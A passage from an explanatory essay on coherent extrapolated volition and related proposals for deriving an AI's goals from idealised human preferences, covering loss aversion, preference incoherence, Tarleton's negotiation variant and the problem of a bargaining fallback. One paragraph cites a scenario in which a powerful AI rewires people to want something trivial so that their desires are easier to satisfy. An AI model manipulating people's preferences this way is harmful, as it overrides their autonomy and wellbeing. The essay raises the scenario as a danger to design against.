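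He suggests that the AI build a model that predicts how a person makes decisions, then turn it into a "construed volition" with a coherent utility function. It would judge abstract models of the lives the person could lead. Since it would not live those lives, it would have nothing to forget, which avoids the amnesia problem. The models must be abstract because a detailed enough simulation of a life might itself be a conscious person.

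The reply also suggests a reason for the informed self's contempt. People typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain, so a self who had known perfection might see ordinary life as a terrible loss. A judge who scored outcomes without reference to her own position would avoid this mistake and count improvements to an ordinary life as large gains.

Yudkowsky finds it harder to say how the judge should respond to the desires people would have in other lives. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think taking heroin was an excellent idea, but he does not want this to count as a reason to give him any. The judge should therefore care about his possible selves without adopting their desires. He also says he doesn't know how something without conscious experiences could model them accurately.

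The reply seems to assume the coherence in dispute, since it starts by giving the judge one utility function. Yudkowsky says that any rational agent needs one, but also that getting it from a messy model of a human is not simple. He does not claim that people already have coherent utility functions, and his 2004 essay denied that they do. The problem is that inconsistent preferences can be made consistent in several ways.

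For example, suppose a woman values each week of holiday and each £1,000 of pay at one point, but counts losses double. One job offers two more weeks of holiday, and the other pays £3,000 more. If she has the first job, moving would gain her 3 points and cost her 4, so she would rather stay. If she has the second, moving would gain her 2 points and cost her 6, so again she would rather stay. A theorist could score the two jobs in at least three ways:

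| How to count gains and losses | Job with more holiday | Job with more pay |
|---|---|---|
| Measured from the job with more holiday | 0 | −1 |
| Measured from the job with more pay | −4 | 0 |
| At face value, with losses no longer doubled | 2 | 3 |

Each row is a consistent set of scores, but the job with more holiday scores highest in the first row and the job with more pay scores highest in the others. Counting gains and losses equally is not a neutral choice, because it treats the woman's stronger reaction to losses as an error, and she might reject that even after reflection. Yudkowsky's reply allows for people being incoherent now, but it requires a justified way to make them coherent, and the critics doubt that there is one.

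He deals more briefly with Sobel's problem of too many voices. He says that the plan always included studying a range of possible selves, and that only the available hardware limits how many voices can be modelled. More computing power would let an AI model more of them, but would not settle what the AI should do when they disagreed.

Leaving people's preferences inconsistent could be dangerous. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, consider an extremely powerful AI whose goal is to satisfy as many human desires as possible. No world could satisfy incoherent preferences, so the AI might do better by rewiring people to want something easy, such as lying on the ground. They recommend theories based on ideal preferences as more promising. Such a theory still has to stop the AI from making people easier to please. One safeguard would be to extrapolate people's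 wishes only once, based on what people are like before the AI acts, so that it gains nothing by changing them later.

### Extrapolating first and negotiating afterwards

Nick Tarleton's 2010 paper describes Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, as a way to discover what goals people would, on reflection, want powerful AIs to have. crazy88 and their co-author quote a variant Tarleton suggested, in which the AI extrapolates each person separately by correcting factual mistakes and modelling reflection. The extrapolated people then negotiate a combined utility function for the AI to follow.

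In Yudkowsky's version, people influence one another while their wishes are still forming. Tarleton's variant idealises each person separately and lets them negotiate only once everyone's wishes are settled. It therefore depends more on personal CEV, because each negotiator must already have wishes clear enough to bargain over. Like the woman who kept paying the broker to change her life, a negotiator with circular preferences could make a series of concessions and end up back where she started.

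Any negotiation also needs a fallback in case the parties don't agree. In Bostrom's original parliament, each member then has some chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg objected that this gives enormous power to anyone who truly wants others to suffer, and Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note that he added to Arbital in 2023. Suppose that 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else. Everyone else values that hell at −100, a good future at 1 and an empty future at 0. If talks fail, their expected value is

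0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

They would therefore do better to give all the world's resources to the 1% in return for a promise not to create the hell. Even negotiators with perfectly coherent preferences would accept this bargain, so idealisation does not solve the problem. The same could happen in a parliament for one person if it used this fallback and one of its members despised her actual self.

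A combined utility function is also the most demanding option, because it ranks every future and measures the differences between them. Yudkowsky's AI can work with less, since it can leave alone whatever people disagree about. Tarleton's negotiators could also settle for less by agreeing only on a list of futures to exclude. Each negotiator would only have to compare that list with the fallback to decide whether to accept it.

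### Who chooses the method

Baum (2020) argues that CEV and similar proposals have a weak ethical foundation because society has no single combined view for an AI to discover. Designers must decide whose views count, how to identify those views and how to combine them. Choosing between pairwise and global idealisation is part of deciding how to identify views, and it can change the result even if designers agree on whose views count and how to combine them.

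Arbital proposes counting the views of everyone now alive. The AI could later include animals or the dead if people's extrapolated wishes favoured it. A commenter replies that this starting point is less obvious than it seems, since a rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence, and a parent of many children might want to count future generations. The commenter adds that equal weighting would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, so it may not prevent the conflict over AI that the proposal is meant to avoid.

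Yudkowsky accepts that programmers' choices will have large effects, but thinks they only need a first procedure good enough to work out which procedure people would prefer. He recognises that different starting points might lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard, and would accept any that gave people a good world to live in.

This approach could settle the choice between pairwise and global idealisation if they were the only two candidates, because the two definitions give the same result whenever there are just two options. With a parliament as a third candidate, their results might differ. If informed people preferred global idealisation to pairwise idealisation, a parliament to global idealisation, and pairwise idealisation to a parliament, an AI that kept replacing its method with one they preferred would never stop. A limit on the number of replacements would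 end the process, but the final method would then depend on the method the AI started with and the limit its programmers chose.
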